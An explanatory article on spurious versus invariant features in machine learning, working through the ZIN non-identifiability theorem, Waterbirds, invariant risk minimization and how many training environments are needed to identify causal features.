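# Can spurious and invariant features be separated without auxiliary information, and what does the answer mean for last-layer retraining?

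## What are spurious and invariant features, and what counts as auxiliary information?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a diagnosis to an X-ray. A training algorithm searches for a rule that fits a set of labelled examples, and any pattern that predicts the label in those examples may end up in the rule, even if it has nothing to do with the task. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a well-known case. Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals, and the network learned to use a metal token that technicians lay on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position helped to predict the disease.

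The token is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. An invariant feature keeps the same relation to the label across conditions. Damage visible in the lungs is much closer to being invariant.

Two results seem to give opposite answers to whether an algorithm can tell spurious features from invariant ones without auxiliary information. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that inputs and labels alone do not determine which features are invariant. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that refitting only the final layer of an ordinary network often undoes most of the harm that spurious features cause. Comparing the two results requires knowing what each paper means by "invariant" and what information it allows the algorithm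 to have.

### The classifier and its training

Both papers describe a classifier as a feature extractor followed by a linear last layer. The feature extractor, Φ, turns an input x into a list of numbers. In an image network, it consists of every layer except the last. For each class, the last layer multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds up the products, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest total. A number can therefore contain a lot of information about the input but have almost no effect on the prediction if its weights are close to zero.

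Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks Φ and the last-layer weights w together so as to make the average loss on the training data as small as possible:

minimize over Φ and w: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w·Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, and the loss ℓ grows as the prediction for xᵢ gets further from the true label yᵢ. The formula weights all examples equally and includes no information about where an example came from or whether a pattern will still hold next year.

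In this literature, "feature" sometimes means one of the numbers in Φ(x) and sometimes a property of the thing in the picture, such as the shape of a bird. Lin and colleagues keep the two apart by writing the input as X = q(Xᵥ, Xₛ), where Xᵥ stands for the invariant properties, Xₛ for the spurious ones, and q for a function that mixes them into, say, pixels. They assume that q never turns two different combinations into the same input, so the mixing loses no information about the properties. The goal is for Φ to recover Xᵥ and leave out Xₛ.

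### Waterbirds, groups and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the standard test case by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the background is the spurious attribute.

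A group consists of the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, which gives Waterbirds four groups. The 4,795 training images divide among them as follows:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers but assign them to the wrong birds, with 3,498 for waterbirds on water and 56 for landbirds on water. The 95% rule fits either assignment, so it can't be used to tell which is correct. But Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land, which determines the other three sizes. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on training without group labels, lists all four sizes as in the table above.

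A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the training images correctly, or 95%, and gets the other 240 wrong. Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds with ERM. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

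The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so 97.3% is the accuracy one would expect on new data with the same group proportions. ERM's worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the training settings, so there is no single ERM baseline on Waterbirds to use when comparing papers. In the same paper, it falls to 21.3% under a strong penalty on large weights, and to 6.7% when training stops after a single pass through the data.

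Validation data are the examples that researchers hold back to choose settings, and they are normally a random slice of the training data. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues instead split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, unlike in the training set, so that they could measure the rare groups reliably and compare methods with stable settings. They say that a typical application would not offer this. The balanced validation set is also a source of information, because the background does not predict the label in it.

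### Environments and the pooled distribution

An environment is a set of conditions under which part of the data was collected, such as one hospital or one year. Each environment has its own distribution of inputs and labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs of cows and camels to explain why environments help. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another, green predicts "cow" in both countries, but the strength of the link varies, which shows that green is a spurious feature.

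Mixing the two collections erases that clue. If environment e supplies a share αₑ of the data, the mixture has the pooled distribution

P(X, Y) = Σₑ αₑ Pₑ(X, Y)

and with equal numbers of cows from each country, the mixture has 85% of its cows on pasture and no trace of the 80 and the 90. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that people do this to themselves. The original NIST handwriting data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST, the popular dataset of digits drawn from it, carefully shuffled the writers together.

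In Waterbirds, a group label identifies an image's background, while an environment label only identifies which collection the image belongs to. An algorithm given environment labels still has to work out what differs between the collections. Each environment can contain all four groups, in its own proportions.

### Three meanings of "invariant"

So far "invariant" has meant a stable relation to the label. The impossibility proof uses a causal definition, which requires a structural causal model. Such a model has one equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and an independent random disturbance. No variable may cause itself, directly or indirectly. An intervention replaces some of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged, and each intervention produces a new environment.

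Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example with three equations:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a direct cause of Y, the quantity to predict, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Let σ² be 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments. The coefficient for X₂ alone is σ²/(σ² + ½), or about 0.95 in the first environment and 0.98 in the second. A regression on both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1), or roughly 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² is 10. Ordinary fitting therefore relies almost entirely on X₂, because X₂ is a much less noisy measurement of Y. An intervention that sets X₂ to a million would ruin this regression's prediction but would not affect a prediction from X₁ alone.

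Lin and colleagues define invariant features as the direct causes of the label, and they note that the literature has no single definition. Arjovsky and colleagues call a representation invariant if the expected label, given the representation, is the same in every environment. The two definitions agree if the environments include every intervention that leaves the mechanism behind the label intact, because then, according to Arjovsky and colleagues, only a predictor that uses exactly the direct causes is invariant across all of them. With fewer environments, other features can also meet the second definition.

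In a looser usage, the invariant feature is whatever the designer wants the classifier to use. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) calls the bird the invariant feature of Waterbirds in this sense. Kirichenko and colleagues say "core feature", which is the better term because it makes no claim about causes. They also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious attribute. The labels for the two tasks would match on 4,555 of the 4,795 images in the standard training set, yet the core feature of one task is the spurious feature of the other.

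An example from Bell and Wang shows how the three meanings differ. The phase of the moon governs both the range of the tides and the peak brightness of the night. Suppose someone wants to predict the tidal range from the brightness. Brightness does not cause tides, so it fails the causal definition. But its relation to the tides is the same this decade as last, so it passes the stability test over those two environments, and would fail only if someone added a third environment with floodlights. Whether it is the "right" feature depends on the designer. A harbour master with a light meter might accept it, but an oceanographer would not.

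Most of the field does not use the causal meaning. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found a causal definition in 12 of them. In 126, a correlation was judged by whether it holds on unseen data, and in 104 by whether it is relevant to the task, usually without saying what makes something relevant. Even formal definitions can be ambiguous. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label. But a background that matches the label in 95% of the training images is predictive in those images, so the definition makes sense only if "predictive" means predictive everywhere.

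The causal definition also fits some tasks badly. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a program that screens photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The disease causes the appearance of the photograph, so nothing in the image is a direct cause of the label, and the definition, read strictly, implies that the image has no invariant features. In their account, the disease shows itself in the same way across clinics in the part of the image that lighting and worn cameras do not affect. The chance of disease given a certain kind of damage may still differ between clinics, because the disease is more common at some of them. Wang and Veitch identify three families of causal structure in which an invariant part of the input makes sense, and that part is exactly the set of direct causes in only one of them.

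Waterbirds avoids these troubles by construction. Sagawa and colleagues derived the label from the species and then chose the background to suit the label, so the bird is a cause of the label, has a stable relation to it, and is what the designers wanted a model to use. This makes the benchmark clean, but it also means that the benchmark can't show how the three meanings might pick out different features.

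### What a learner may have to go on

Algorithms for this problem differ in what their users feed them. Roughly in order of how much they give away, the possible inputs are:

- Pooled pairs: inputs and labels from all environments, mixed, with no record of origin.
- Side variables that come with each example. Lin and colleagues mention the time index in a series, the coordinates of a satellite image, metadata, and human annotations. These do not name the environments but may vary along with them.
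- Environment labels, which sort the examples into collections.
- Group labels, which state the spurious attribute of each example. They may cover the whole training set or only a small validation set, and somebody must first have decided which attribute is spurious.
- Data from another distribution, such as the Waterbirds validation set. This one is hard to rank. It can help even without a single group label, because somebody has already broken the link between background and bird.

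Everything on this list after the pooled pairs is auxiliary information. An algorithm can also have an inductive bias, which is an assumption that makes it prefer some explanations of the data to others. The assumption may be explicit or implicit in the choice of network or training procedure. For instance, several methods assume that an ordinary network will learn the spurious feature first. An inductive bias narrows the set of explanations available to the algorithm but adds no data.

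The theorem of Lin and colleagues concerns a learner with pooled pairs and neither of these aids. The invariant features are then not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine which ones they are. The abstract gives the full condition, that the task is impossible "without further inductive biases or additional information". Short summaries tend to omit the inductive biases, as the paper's own introduction does when it calls learning invariant features without environment labels "in theory impossible". This shorter version is too strong because it would make every method that succeeds on pooled pairs a counterexample, when such a method may only have made an assumption that happens to be true of the data at hand.

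## Why can the training data alone not tell the two apart?

Lin and colleagues begin with a simple case that has one label, Y, and two binary features, X₁ and X₂. The algorithm receives the features as separate columns and has unlimited examples, so it only has to work out which feature is invariant. No algorithm can do this reliably, because two different processes generate exactly the same data, and the feature that is invariant in one is spurious in the other.

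### Two processes and one pooled distribution

In the first process, X₁ is a cause of the label and X₂ is an effect of it:

- X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Y equals X₁ with probability 0.75 and otherwise takes the opposite value.
- X₂ equals Y with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2.

In the second process, the features trade places and the probabilities change:

- X₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
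- Y equals X₂ with probability 0.85 and otherwise takes the opposite value.
- X₁ equals Y with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2.

Each environment supplies half of the examples. To compare the two processes, we only need to know how often each feature matches the label. Whether X₁ matches is independent of whether X₂ does, so we multiply their probabilities. In the first process, both features match with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 in environment 1 and 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 in environment 2, which average 0.6375. In the second process, they match with probability 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 and 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595, which also average 0.6375. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

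| Features that match Y | First process, env. 1 | First process, env. 2 | First process, pooled | Second process, env. 1 | Second process, env. 2 | Second process, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | **0.6375** | 0.680 | 0.595 | **0.6375** |
| Only X₁ | 0.150 | 0.075 | **0.1125** | 0.120 | 0.105 | **0.1125** |
| Only X₂ | 0.200 | 0.225 | **0.2125** | 0.170 | 0.255 | **0.2125** |
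| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | **0.0375** | 0.030 | 0.045 | **0.0375** |

The pooled columns agree because 0.85 is the average of 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.75 is the average of 0.8 and 0.7. After mixing, X₁ matches the label 75% of the time and X₂ matches it 85% of the time under both processes. Both processes also produce equal numbers of zeros and ones for Y, and each row of the table splits evenly between the two labels. The two processes therefore give X₁, X₂ and Y the same joint distribution.

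If two processes generate data with the same distribution, a training algorithm will produce the same classifier from both, or the same distribution of classifiers if it is randomized. That classifier may depend on X₁, X₂ or both, but it cannot depend on the invariant feature alone under both processes. More examples would only make the estimates of the four pooled probabilities more precise.

Ordinary training settles on X₂. When the two features agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.6375 out of 0.675). When they disagree, X₂ is right 65% of the time (0.2125 out of 0.325). The most accurate rule therefore always follows X₂, and it is right 85% of the time. Under the second process, the rule keeps this accuracy in any environment that doesn't change how the label is generated. Under the first process, its accuracy falls to 10% in an environment where X₂ matches the label only 10% of the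 time.

With environment labels, we can tell which process produced the data. If X₁ matches the label in 75% of cases in both environments while X₂'s match rate rises from 80% to 90%, the data come from the first process. If X₂'s match rate stays at 85% while X₁'s falls from 80% to 70%, the data come from the second.

### The same example with coloured digits

Lin and colleagues repeated the example with images. CMNIST, an existing benchmark of handwritten digits coloured red or green, follows the first process, with the digit's shape as X₁ and its colour as X₂. They built a counterpart, MCOLOR, using the second process, so colour is invariant and shape is spurious. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of the images.

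They compared ERM with three other methods. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) receives the environment labels and looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment. EIIL infers environments with the help of an ordinary model, and LfF gives extra weight to examples that a biased network gets wrong. As a reference, they also ran ERM on the invariant feature alone. Accuracies are in percent:

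| Method | Environment labels | CMNIST, training | CMNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, invariant feature only | No | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| ERM | No | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| LfF | No | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |

ERM and LfF do well when colour is invariant and badly when shape is invariant. EIIL shows the opposite pattern because it relies on shape in both datasets. Someone who tested EIIL only on CMNIST would wrongly conclude that it finds invariant features without environment labels.

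Each of these three methods also has almost the same training accuracy on CMNIST and MCOLOR, as it should if the pooled data have the same distribution. IRM's training accuracies differ by more than 13 points because IRM also receives the environment labels, which differ between the two datasets.

The results for ERM, EIIL and LfF follow the theory closely. Suppose a classifier predicts the common value when shape and colour agree, and follows the shape in a fraction r of the cases where they disagree. In the CMNIST test set, both features match the label in 7.5% of the images, shape alone in 67.5% and colour alone in 2.5%. The classifier's accuracy there is 0.075 + 0.675r + 0.025(1 − r), or 0.10 + 0.65r. The same reasoning gives 0.85 − 0.75r on MCOLOR. ERM's 14.5% on CMNIST implies that r is about 0.07, which predicts 79.8% on MCOLOR, against a measured 80.1%. For EIIL the prediction is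 19.0% against a measured 17.8%, and for LfF it is 72.1% against 74.2%. IRM's result on CMNIST would predict about 20% on MCOLOR, but IRM reached 84.7%.

The two formulas also limit how accurate a classifier of this kind can be across both test sets. The worse of the two test accuracies is highest when r is about 0.54, where both are about 45%, which is worse than random guessing. The limit is this low because the shift in the test sets is severe. A milder shift would raise it, but the training data would still not determine which feature the classifier should drop.

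Real datasets can contain a similar ambiguity. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) describes a network trained to assign gene labels to specimens pooled from several studies. Each of the 16 gene labels came from a single study, and the network's mistakes stayed almost entirely within the specimen's own study and background strain. The pattern of right and wrong answers would be the same whether the network had learned the biology or had learned to recognise the study, even though the mistakes look biologically sensible. On the broader task of telling mutants from controls, the researchers could match specimens by their recorded origin, and the network then did only modestly well. A record of the study is less useful for the gene labels, because each label occurs in only one study.

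### The general theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 in the paper extends the example to nearly any data. According to the theorem, for invariant features Xᵥ, spurious features Xₛ and pooled distribution P(X, Y), there is another pair of features, X′ᵥ and X′ₛ, with two properties:

- X′ᵥ differs from Xᵥ and includes at least some of the spurious features Xₛ.
- A process in which X′ᵥ is invariant and X′ₛ is spurious, together with some noise variables, generates the same distribution P(X, Y).

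The theorem has one condition, P(Xₛ, Y) ≠ 0. The proof never uses it, but it is probably meant to ensure that the spurious features are related to the label. Otherwise, the new process would include a "cause" of Y that has no effect on Y.

The proof builds the second process from the first, using a standard way to simulate a random variable. If F(y) is the probability that Y is at most y, and η is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then the smallest y for which F(y) ≥ η has the same distribution as Y. This value is the inverse distribution function at η, written F⁻¹(η). The same method works for a conditional distribution, such as that of Y given Xₛ. For a single invariant feature, the proof has four steps.

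1. **Swap the roles.** Let X′ᵥ = Xₛ. The old spurious feature keeps its distribution but now comes first in the causal order.

2. **Rebuild the label.** Let F(y | x) = P(Y ≤ y | Xₛ = x). Draw uniform noise η₁, independent of everything else, and set Y′ = F⁻¹(η₁ | X′ᵥ). The new label is at most y exactly when η₁ ≤ F(y | X′ᵥ), so Y′ has the same distribution given X′ᵥ as the old label had given Xₛ.

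3. **Rebuild the old invariant feature as an effect.** Let G be the conditional distribution function of Xᵥ given Y and Xₛ. Draw a second independent uniform number η₂ and set X′ₛ = G⁻¹(η₂ | Y′, X′ᵥ).

4. **Multiply.** The new process has the joint distribution P(X′ᵥ) P(Y′ | X′ᵥ) P(X′ₛ | Y′, X′ᵥ). Each factor equals its counterpart in P(Xₛ) P(Y | Xₛ) P(Xᵥ | Y, Xₛ), and that product is just another way to write the original joint distribution.

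To generate inputs from the features, the new process uses the original mixing function q with its two arguments swapped, so the inputs also have the same distribution as before.

For the first process in the numerical example, the recipe starts from X₂. Given X₂ = 1, the pooled label is 0 with probability 0.15 and 1 with probability 0.85. Step 2 therefore sets the label to 0 if η₁ is at most 0.15 and to 1 otherwise, so Y equals X₂ with probability 0.85. In step 3, X₁ must match the label with probability 0.6375/0.85 = 0.75 when X₂ matches it, and with probability 0.1125/0.15 = 0.75 when X₂ does not. Step 3 therefore makes X₁ a copy of the label that is wrong a quarter of the time.

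If there are several invariant features, the proof makes only one of them spurious. The new invariant set contains the other old invariant features and all the old spurious ones. An algorithm can therefore classify almost every feature correctly and still have no basis for classifying the last one.

### Adding the environments

The recipe recovers the second process, except that X₁ matches the label with probability 0.75 in every environment instead of 0.8 in one and 0.7 in the other. The general proof matches the pooled distribution but does not construct environments. This is enough to make X₁ spurious under the causal definition of Lin and colleagues, because X₁ is no longer a direct cause of the label. A reader who defines a spurious feature by its unstable link to the label could object that nothing in the rebuilt process is unstable.

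Closing the gap usually takes one more step. Let K(x | y, v) be the distribution of the new spurious feature given the label y and the new invariant features v. Choose two different distributions K₁ and K₂ whose average is K, and use K₁ in environment 1 and K₂ in environment 2. Leave everything else as it was. With equal shares of data, the pooled distribution is

½ P(v) P(y | v) K₁(x | y, v) + ½ P(v) P(y | v) K₂(x | y, v) = P(v) P(y | v) K(x | y, v)

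which is the distribution from the proof. The mechanism behind the label, P(y | v), is the same in both environments. One way to get K₁ and K₂ is to multiply K by 1 + h and by 1 − h, where h is a function with values between −1 and 1 that averages zero under K. In the numerical example, taking h = 1/15 where X₁ matches the label and h = −1/5 where it does not turns 0.75 into 0.8 and 0.7.

The split is impossible if K is deterministic, because a distribution that puts all its weight on one value is not the average of two different distributions. Image benchmarks face a second limit. If a feature determines the label without error in the pooled data, it also does so in every environment in the pool, so no split can make its link to the label look unstable. Waterbirds is close to this case, since the species fixes the label. Theorem 1 still provides a rival causal explanation, in which the background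 causes the label and the bird is an effect that has so far matched the label perfectly, with the link between them breaking only where nobody has collected data. Environment labels do not expose such a feature either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that the invariant part can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data if the environments do not vary the spurious features.

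Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a version of the theorem that includes environments. Their inputs are graphs, such as molecules, made of two pieces. One piece disagrees with the label at the same rate α in every environment, and the other disagrees at rate β₁ in one environment and β₂ in the other. The pooled data depend only on α and the average of β₁ and β₂. A second set of environments, in which the first piece's rate varies but averages α and the second piece's rate stays fixed at the average of β₁ and β₂, therefore gives the same pooled data. The two-process example fits this pattern. In the first process the fixed rate is 0.25 and the varying rates are 0.2 and 0.1, and in the second the fixed rate is 0.15 and the varying rates are 0.2 and 0.3.

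In this version, the label generates both the invariant and the spurious features, so neither causes the label. "Invariant" here means only that a feature's relation to the label is stable. The difficulty of telling the two apart from training data alone therefore does not depend on defining invariant features as causes of the label.

Chen and colleagues propose an assumption to exclude such cases, that the same feature has the stronger link to the label in every environment. They write that this resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but both processes in the counterexample satisfy the assumption and still have identical pooled data. X₂ matches the label more often than X₁ in both environments of the first process (0.8 and 0.9 against 0.75) and in both environments of the second (0.85 against 0.8 and 0.7). An algorithm would also have to know whether the stronger feature is the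 invariant one.

### What the theorem leaves open

EIIL's 67.2% on CMNIST is a real success, and it is consistent with the theorem. The theorem shows that no method is guaranteed to pick out the right features from pooled data alone, because whenever a method does so, a different process could have produced the same pooled data and made the same choice wrong. That other process may never occur in practice, so a method can still succeed on particular datasets.

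The theorem should worry practitioners more if the rival process is believable. The general proof allows any function, and for photographs the inverse distribution functions in steps 2 and 3 could be extremely contrived. Someone who rules out contrived mechanisms may therefore rule out the rival too. The numerical example does not have this weakness, because its two processes have equations of the same form and differ only in their probabilities. Most people would still guess that shape, not colour, is the invariant feature of handwritten digits, but they would be using knowledge about digits that is not in the pooled data.

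Recent work on removing spurious features without labels is consistent with this reading. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies networks fine-tuned on a new task. It proves that the direction associated with a spurious factor can be recovered from the change in the network's weights alone, under several assumptions, including that the correlation is not a natural one. The paper states that its error bound is vacuous when these assumptions fail. A user can then inspect the candidate directions and judge whether they represent something worth removing, which brings in human knowledge.

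The theorem also does not affect ordinary prediction. If future data come from the same mixture as the training data, following X₂ is the best rule under both processes, whichever feature is invariant. The theorem does not prevent a network from representing the two features separately, either. In the numerical example, the network is given the features already separated and lacks only the knowledge of which one is invariant.

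### Related results in other fields

Lin and colleagues compare their theorem to older results in causal discovery, independent component analysis and unsupervised disentanglement. All of these results use the same kind of argument, which is that a second explanation fits everything observable but gives a different answer. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observations. They use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2.

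Causal discovery is the attempt to infer from observations what causes what. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) gives formulas for two normally distributed variables that fit both causal directions. For instance, let X have variance 1 and let Y = X + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The same joint distribution results if Y has variance 2 and X = 0.5Y + noise, with noise of variance 0.5. The two models differ only in what they predict for interventions. Setting X to 10 moves the average of Y to 10 in the first model but doesn't change Y in the second.

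The same ambiguity arises for distributions other than the normal. *Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) proves that any joint distribution of two discrete variables fits a causal model in either direction, which is the closest result to the two-process example. *CDFM* (Qiao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states the result for any two random variables. That paper is about a large model pretrained on synthetic data to infer causal structure, and it states explicitly that such a model still needs assumptions. Pretraining exposes the model to a broad range of assumed mechanisms, and the paper's guarantee holds only if, within that range, no wrong causal structure can produce the same distribution as the true one.

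Independent component analysis tries to recover independent source signals from recordings that mix them. If the mixing is linear and the sources are normally distributed, any rotation of the sources fits the data equally well. For example, if s₁ and s₂ are two such sources with variance 1, then (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are also independent and have the same distributions. This ambiguity disappears for linear mixtures if the sources are not normally distributed, but it remains if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function.

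Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the nonlinear result to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. He took the conditional distribution function of one variable given another and applied it to the first variable, which produces a new variable independent of the second. Almost any function of the data could therefore be mistaken for a source, because the construction always yields another variable independent of it. In steps 2 and 3 of the proof of Theorem 1, Lin and colleagues use the same tool in reverse to turn independent noise into a variable.

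Disentanglement has a similar goal for images and other complex data. A disentangled representation has a separate number for each factor that varies, such as an object's position or size. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any set of independent factors z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. Images generated from z and from f(z) then have the same distribution. If a method that uses only the images separates one set of factors, its representation will mix up the other set.

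Locatello and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify these models without the true factor values. They still think the task may be possible, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen inductive bias could exploit. A later paper, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that some models may naturally converge to the true factors.

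Learning whether X causes Y may require an experiment, which can be expensive or unethical. But in the problem Lin and colleagues study, the missing information may just be a record that somebody discarded when pooling the data, as when images from different writers were shuffled together in MNIST.

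## Which extra information is enough?

In the two-process example, a record of which environment each example came from is enough to identify the invariant feature. IRM is the best-known way for a training algorithm to use that record. Many datasets lack such a record but include a time, a place or some other side variable for each example. Lin and colleagues worked out when a side variable can replace the record.

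### Invariant risk minimization

With Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, IRM solves this problem:

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

Suppose the first process generated the data. If Φ keeps only X₁, the best classifier gives the label a 75% chance of matching X₁ in both environments, so the same classifier is best in both. If Φ keeps only X₂, the label's chance of matching X₂ is 80% in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2, so no single classifier is best in both. The same is true if Φ keeps both features, because when they disagree, X₂ is right 57% of the time in environment 1 and 75% in environment 2. In the second process, the same reasoning rules out X₁ and leaves X₂.

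For this to work, the loss has to depend on the predicted probabilities. If it only counted mistakes, IRM would accept the spurious feature, because "follow X₂" would be the best rule in both environments of the first process, where X₂ predicts the label correctly more often than X₁ does.

Lin and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty, which is the amount by which the loss would fall if each environment had a classifier of its own. For the two-process example, we can calculate both quantities exactly. The table assumes unlimited data and the logarithmic loss:

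| Features used | Loss, either process | Penalty, first process | Penalty, second process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 0.562 | 0 | 0.0067 |
| X₂ | 0.423 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Both | 0.354 | 0.0085 | 0.0039 |

The losses are the same for both processes because the pooled data are the same. Only the penalties differ, and they depend on the environment labels. If we multiply the penalty by 30 and add it to the loss, the classifier that uses only X₁ has the lowest total in the first process, and the one that uses only X₂ has the lowest total in the second. The multiplier has to be large because the penalties are small. If it is below about 24, the classifier that uses both features has the lowest total in the first process.

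A predictor that uses no features also has zero penalty, because half the labels are ones in every environment. IRM selects the invariant feature over no features only because its objective includes the loss as well as the penalty.

In a large network, the original constraint would require solving one training problem inside another. Practitioners therefore use an approximation called IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the final score and w is a fixed multiplier of 1:

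minimize over Φ: Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

A nonzero gradient means scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss in that environment. For example, in the first process, a classifier that assigns 85% probability to the label X₂ indicates is overconfident in environment 1 and underconfident in environment 2, so the penalty is positive in both. But IRMv1 checks only one number per environment, so it is weaker than the original constraint. A flexible network may pass the check and still use a spurious feature.

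In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) measured how much IRMv1 helps and harms text classification. They kept a pretrained language network fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, once with ERM and once with IRMv1. The tasks were to recognize helpful book reviews, the topics of news articles and the genres of films. On each task they created a shortcut in three ways: the label produced it, a hidden common cause linked it to the label, or the selection of examples linked it to the label. With selection, for instance, the shortcut agreed with the label in 70% of the examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in none of the test examples.

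IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM on the test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate, because it did not use a shortcut that still worked there.

These environments were designed to expose the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues report that when other researchers used the natural genres of a text collection as environments, IRM helped little, but that it helped more when the environments differed in how common a known bias was. Environment labels are therefore useful only if the environments differ in the right way.

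### How many environments are needed?

Two environments are enough in the two-process example, which has a single spurious feature whose link to the label changes between them. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, give small examples in which two are too few. One of them has the following equations, where each noise term has a standard deviation of 0.1:

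- x₁ = 0, 2 or 5 in environments 1, 2 and 3, plus noise
- y = x₁ + 0.5 + noise in all three environments
- x₂ = y + 0.1 + noise in environments 1 and 2, but x₁ + y + 0.1 + noise in environment 3

Here x₁ causes y, and x₂ is an effect of y. The relation between x₂ and y doesn't change between the first two environments, so both x₁ alone and the pair pass the invariance test. Wu and colleagues' method assigns a probability to every set of features, and with two environments it divides the probability between these two sets. With all three, it settles on x₁ alone.

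The choice matters for prediction. Based on the first two environments, the best predictor that uses both features is the average of x₁ + 0.5 and x₂ − 0.1. At a typical point in the third environment, where x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 10.6, this predictor gives 8, but y is 5.5.

A tie can also hide a real cause. In another of their examples, y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.1 + noise, and x₂ has a mean of 0.5 in the first two environments. Because x₂ behaves the same way in both, leaving it out does not make the relation between x₁ and y look unstable. A third environment, where x₂ has a mean of −0.5, shows that x₁ alone is not enough.

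Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, gives general conditions that exclude both kinds of tie. As long as no environment changes the mechanism behind the label, the direct causes of the label always form an invariant set. They are the smallest invariant set if the environments also meet two requirements:

- Any set that contains an effect of the label has a different relation to the label in at least two environments.
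- Any set that lacks a direct cause of the label has a different relation to the label in at least two environments.

Even then, the direct causes are not the only invariant set, because any set that contains all of them and no effects of the label is also invariant. With unlimited data, the additional features don't harm prediction, because they add no information about the label once the direct causes are known. In Patel's simulations with eight features, three direct causes and five environments, a statistical test accepted 92% to 100% of the sets made by adding one such feature to the direct causes.

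When the environments don't meet these requirements, the result depends on how a method chooses among invariant feature sets. A method that chooses the smallest set gets the example with the effect right, but it omits a cause in the example with two causes. It also returns no features in the two-process example, because the empty set is invariant. IRM chooses the invariant set with the lowest loss, so it finds both causes and solves the two-process example, but it keeps the effect x₂ when there are only two environments.

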